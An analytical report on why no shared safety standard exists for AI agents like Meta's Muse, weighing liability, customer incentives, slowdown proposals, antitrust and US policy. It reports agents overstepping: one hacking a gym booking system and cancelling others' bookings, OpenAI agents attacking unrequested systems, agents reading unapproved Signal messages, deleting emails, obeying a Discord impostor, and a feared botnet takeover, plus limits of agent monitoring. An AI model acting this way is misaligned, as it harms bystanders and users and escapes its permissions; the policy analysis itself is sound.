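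The hardest conflict is between monitoring and encryption. OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra in its products, including dots, for signs of misbehavior. This requires access to what the agent reads and writes. Meta is limiting its own access in some features. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reports that Meta will not save Incognito Chat conversations or be able to see them. If Meta also encrypts Muse's virtual computers with keys that only users hold, as it has promised, its staff could no longer look inside one to find out where a strange bank balance came from.

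The maker could run the monitor inside the encrypted computer and have it warn only the user. The monitor could send the company a count of each kind of alert, without any text from the conversations. Independent testers would then have to examine the monitor thoroughly before release, because nobody outside could watch it work afterwards. Users could choose to share a conversation when something went wrong, but they would have no reason to share one if the monitor missed a well-hidden attack.

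## Why no shared standard exists

These conflicts would matter less if companies had enough reason to make safe agents without a standard. On 15 September 2026, a week after Muse's launch, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on X that every AI laboratory has the incentive and the ability to take the time it needs to train its models safely (Zuckerberg, 2026). If he is right, no shared standard exists because companies don't need one.

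### Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg argues that people won't want agents that are "misaligned with them" and ignore what they ask, so a company that neglects the problem will fall behind one that doesn't. He adds that companies face "significant liability" in court if their models cause harm. Both pressures already apply to every company, so each has enough reason to act without waiting for its rivals.

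Zuckerberg's evidence is Muse, which Meta held back for several months to make it safer. He writes that Meta did not first ask its rivals to do the same. He also calls using independent evaluators best practice. He says Meta's AI laboratory already does so "in several areas", which he does not name, and he would like to see more evaluators, and more kinds of them.

Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports a promise from August that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases meet them. Zuckerberg therefore accepts that a company needs criteria and that someone should check its releases against them, but he objects to making companies act together. "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," he told NBC News, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

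### What customers can see

Customers can punish failures they notice, such as missing concert tickets because Muse stopped watching the page, or getting an unwanted Airbnb booking. But the Meta employee whose Muse read her sister's Signal message found out only because Muse mentioned it. Otherwise, she would have had no reason to complain. An agent's handling of private data is much like what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it, as with many car repairs. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users — but not in a good way* warns that agents may behave unexpectedly after people grant them access, so reading the permissions beforehand may not help much either.

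Customers also have too little experience to judge rare failures. If Ben's agent takes 10 actions a day and does serious harm once in 100,000 actions, he can expect to see this about once in 27 years. With an agent ten times safer, he can expect to see it about once in 274 years. He cannot tell the two agents apart by using them, but a company with millions of users could within days.

Zuckerberg could reply that customers don't have to discover failures themselves, since Reuters and TIME investigated Muse, Apple tightened its permissions, and Amazon kept the agent out, all without a shared standard. This is a good reply, though it probably applies better to a famous product like Muse than to a small one that no journalist examines. But even with Muse, Reuters relied on internal posts that Meta had not published, and its report came ten weeks after the launch, after 10 million downloads.

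Paul describes Muse's retention as strong. Most users may have had no trouble, or may not have known about it. A sharp fall in use after the November report would support Zuckerberg's view that customers punish unsafe agents. Steady use would be harder to interpret, since people might have read about the failures and decided the agent was worth the risk.

### People who are not customers

An agent can serve its user well and still harm other people. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500 Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* mentions an Australian man who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent hacked the gym's reservation system and cancelled other people's bookings to make room for him. Those people were not customers of the agent's maker, so they could not punish it by leaving. A customer who cared only about getting into the class might even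 have preferred this agent to one that left other people's bookings alone.

Bystanders have some indirect power. Ben might drop an agent that embarrassed him in front of Ana, and the gym could block agents. Meta also has more reason than a start-up to avoid upsetting bystanders, because many of them use its other products. According to Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, 3.9 billion Meta users could add information about their friends, families and contacts to Muse's memory. That is several hundred times the number of Muse downloads.

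However, bystanders can use this power only if they know what happened and have a better app to switch to. Ana could leave WhatsApp in protest, but Ben's agent might then read her messages on Signal.

### Whether liability is enough

Meta's terms make users responsible for what Muse does, which seems to contradict Zuckerberg's claim about liability. But those terms do not bind Ana, who never accepted them, and they cannot stop a public authority from suing. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US states that it had misled consumers about the harm its social networks could do to children and teenagers. A payment that large gives any company a strong reason to be careful. Reuters reports that the agreement would also require a daily usage limit for teenagers.

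The same case shows how slowly liability can work. The states sued in October 2023, and Meta agreed to pay nearly three years later, for products that teenagers had used for much longer. The states could also combine the complaints of millions of families, while Ana has only one embarrassing message that reached a cake shop, and she may never learn that it did. Liability is weaker still against a volunteer who gives an agent away, or a start-up that would go bankrupt before it paid.

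A published standard could also help courts decide what a careful company would have done. Without one, companies would learn what the law expects only after people had been hurt. Zuckerberg could argue, perhaps rightly, that judges will work this out from real cases, with better evidence than a committee guessing at future harms.

### Whether a company can act alone

Meta released Muse months late, and it still became one of the fastest-growing apps on record. This is fairly good evidence that a company can take extra time without losing the market. It is much weaker evidence that Muse was safe, because knowing how long Meta worked on the agent doesn't tell us what level of safety it reached.

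Other companies fear that they will lose customers if they are cautious. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI leaders that a slowdown may be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Suppose two agent makers each want three more months of testing. If only one waits, the other signs up the customers in the meantime, so both release early with less testing than they wanted. A standard that both had to meet would remove the advantage of releasing first.

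Judging by Muse, this problem may be milder for consumer agents than in the race to build the most capable models. But Meta could advertise Muse to billions of people on its own apps, while a company of ten people might not survive a three-month delay.

Independent evaluators would help in either case. But if one tests Muse with fake emails and another tests ChatGPT with group chats, customers cannot compare the results. The evaluators Zuckerberg wants would be more useful if they ran some of the same tests, and common tests are a large part of what a standard provides.

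### A slowdown is not a product standard

Zuckerberg was responding to calls to slow the development of the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. He pointed to AI's growing ability to build its successors and to a swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

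Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for the others. Next, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with talks with authoritarian governments to follow.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to adopt the evaluator plan. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards for advanced AI but said OpenAI did not need to wait for one, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, sided with Zuckerberg. He said companies should pause if they find a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", as quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,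 2026).

Some of these leaders had already proposed regulators in the summer. The table draws on Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) and, for the proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, on Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

| Leader | Proposed body | Model for it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day | The US aviation regulator |
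| Hassabis | Standards body, funded by industry, that would at first review models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release | FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers |
| Altman | US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards | The International Atomic Energy Agency |

All three proposals are for frontier models. Under Hassabis's plan, testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A model could pass all those tests and still power an agent that forwards Ana's medical details to a cake shop.

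Amodei put standards and a slower pace in the same step of his plan, which may be why people often treat them as one proposal. In November, Paul wrote that Zuckerberg had dismissed calls for industry-wide safety standards, but Zuckerberg's September post does not mention standards. He was arguing about the pace of development, though given what he told NBC, he might well oppose a compulsory standard for agents.

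A slowdown would limit how quickly companies build more capable models, while a product standard would limit what they can offer the public, whichever model they use. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails and the one that obeyed an impostor on Discord ran on models that already existed, so pausing the training of new ones would not have prevented either failure. Companies could also keep releasing products during a pause. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Amodei's estimate that companies are using perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving.

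A rule requiring agents to check a Discord user's permanent ID would hardly slow anyone's research, so a person can agree with Zuckerberg about the slowdown and still want a standard for messaging agents.

Some supporters of a slowdown link it to shared standards. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hopes for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". OpenAI also disagrees with Zuckerberg about relying on each company's judgement. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for more than "voluntary commitments, individual company policies, and isolated regulatory interventions", though again for frontier AI.

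### Divided responsibility and missing measurements

One possible reason nobody has written a shared standard is that no company controls the whole system. When Muse read Signal messages on Android, Meta had made the agent, Google the operating system and Signal the app. The same requests failed on an iPhone, so part of the solution was outside Meta's control.

Meta makes Muse, develops its own models and owns WhatsApp, but it has not published a pass threshold even for Muse's use on WhatsApp. Divided responsibility does not explain why Meta, the company with the most control, has not published a partial standard, though it can explain why a complete one would be hard to write.

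Testers also lack an agreed way to measure safety, and published figures on prompt injection are hard to compare, so setting a maximum failure rate is very difficult. Testers could still check whether an agent obeys the word "stop" or reads an app that its user never approved, but no standards body has adopted a test for messaging agents that covers even those behaviors. If NIST published a common set of attacks next year and companies still set no limits, the lack of measurements would look like a minor cause.

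### Speed, rivalry and secrecy

Standards committees may be too slow for AI agents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI development. He writes that models could hardly program four years ago and now produce most of the leading AI companies' software. ETSI and its partners took 20 months to turn a British code for cameras into a European standard, and agents could change a lot in that time.

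Weak incentives probably explain more of the delay in setting a safety standard than slow procedures do, since other rules for agents appeared quickly. China released seven standards for connecting agents in June 2026, and the card networks drafted rules for agents' purchases within months. Those rules help companies find customers or avoid paying for fraud, whereas a safety test is mostly an expense for the companies that use it, at least at first.

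Rivalry gives companies another reason not to cooperate, but it does not fully explain the lack of a shared standard. After Meta shut competing assistants out of WhatsApp, their makers would naturally suspect any safety rule Meta proposed. But Telegram, Discord and LINE were not part of that dispute and have no safety threshold either. Visa and Mastercard write rules together even though they compete fiercely.

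Companies may also fear that regulators will treat cooperation as collusion. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny can deter even joint safety work that would benefit the public. A contributor to the legal site Lawfare considers a coordinated pause the form of cooperation most likely to raise such concerns. Competitors who agree to hold back their products look much like a cartel. There should be less risk in agreeing, through a body open to everyone, on how to test for leaked messages.

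Proposals in Lawfare include legal protection for companies that cooperate on safety and new guidance from the Department of Justice and the FTC. If companies got that protection and still did not agree on a standard, fear of antitrust law would not have been the main reason they lacked one. Altman has already said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption.

Secrecy about failures makes it harder to know what a standard should prevent. ABC News quotes Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, as saying, "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures." Investigators publish what they learn from air crashes, and regulators and other airlines can act on it. Meta, by contrast, kept its staff's reports on Muse internal. The incidents already known would still justify several clauses, so work on a standard could start before companies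 disclose more.

### The US government's position

British camera makers did little about a voluntary code until Parliament made part of it law. American makers of AI agents have less reason to expect such a law. On 29 September, the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with them rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

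President Donald Trump repeated his opposition to AI regulation at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, but accounts of his words differ. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), citing White House press pool reports, has "robust regulation" instead. The first wording is compatible with a strict American law, but the second seems to reject that too. According to IANS, Trump did not identify any new rule or executive action.

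Neither version rules out voluntary standards, and NIST is still working on them. But companies can ignore a voluntary standard with few consequences if they don't expect it to become mandatory. A firm federal deadline would test this explanation. If companies still failed to agree on a standard with a law approaching, the lack of government pressure could not be the main cause.

The US government has acted when it saw a threat to national security. It intervened twice in the summer to restrict or delay frontier models because of fears about cyberattacks, Axios reports. An executive order also asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing these models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS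 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until the framework is published, it cannot serve as a shared standard, because most developers cannot follow it and customers cannot check it.

### The case against an early standard

People who oppose writing a standard now can point to NIST's password advice. In the early 2000s, NIST advised organisations to require passwords with a mixture of characters and to make people change them regularly. Many people just added a number to the end and raised it by one each time. NIST reversed the advice in 2017, but many employers kept the old rules for years. A standard for agents written in 2026 might similarly require constant approval requests at a time when researchers are learning that people stop reading them.

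Large companies can also use a standard against competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes, which lost by four votes. For frontier AI, Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Critics call the danger regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

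These are strong reasons to write a standard carefully, but weaker explanations for why none exists. The critics are mostly arguing about frontier models, and nobody has proposed a full standard for messaging agents. Whoever writes one could also reduce both risks by requiring results and leaving the methods to each company, setting a date on which every clause expires unless renewed, and publishing the basic tests for free. If small developers objected even to a free test that took an afternoon, the worry about costs would deserve more weight. Some might welcome such a test, since a company of ten people currently has no accepted way to show that its agent is safer than Muse.
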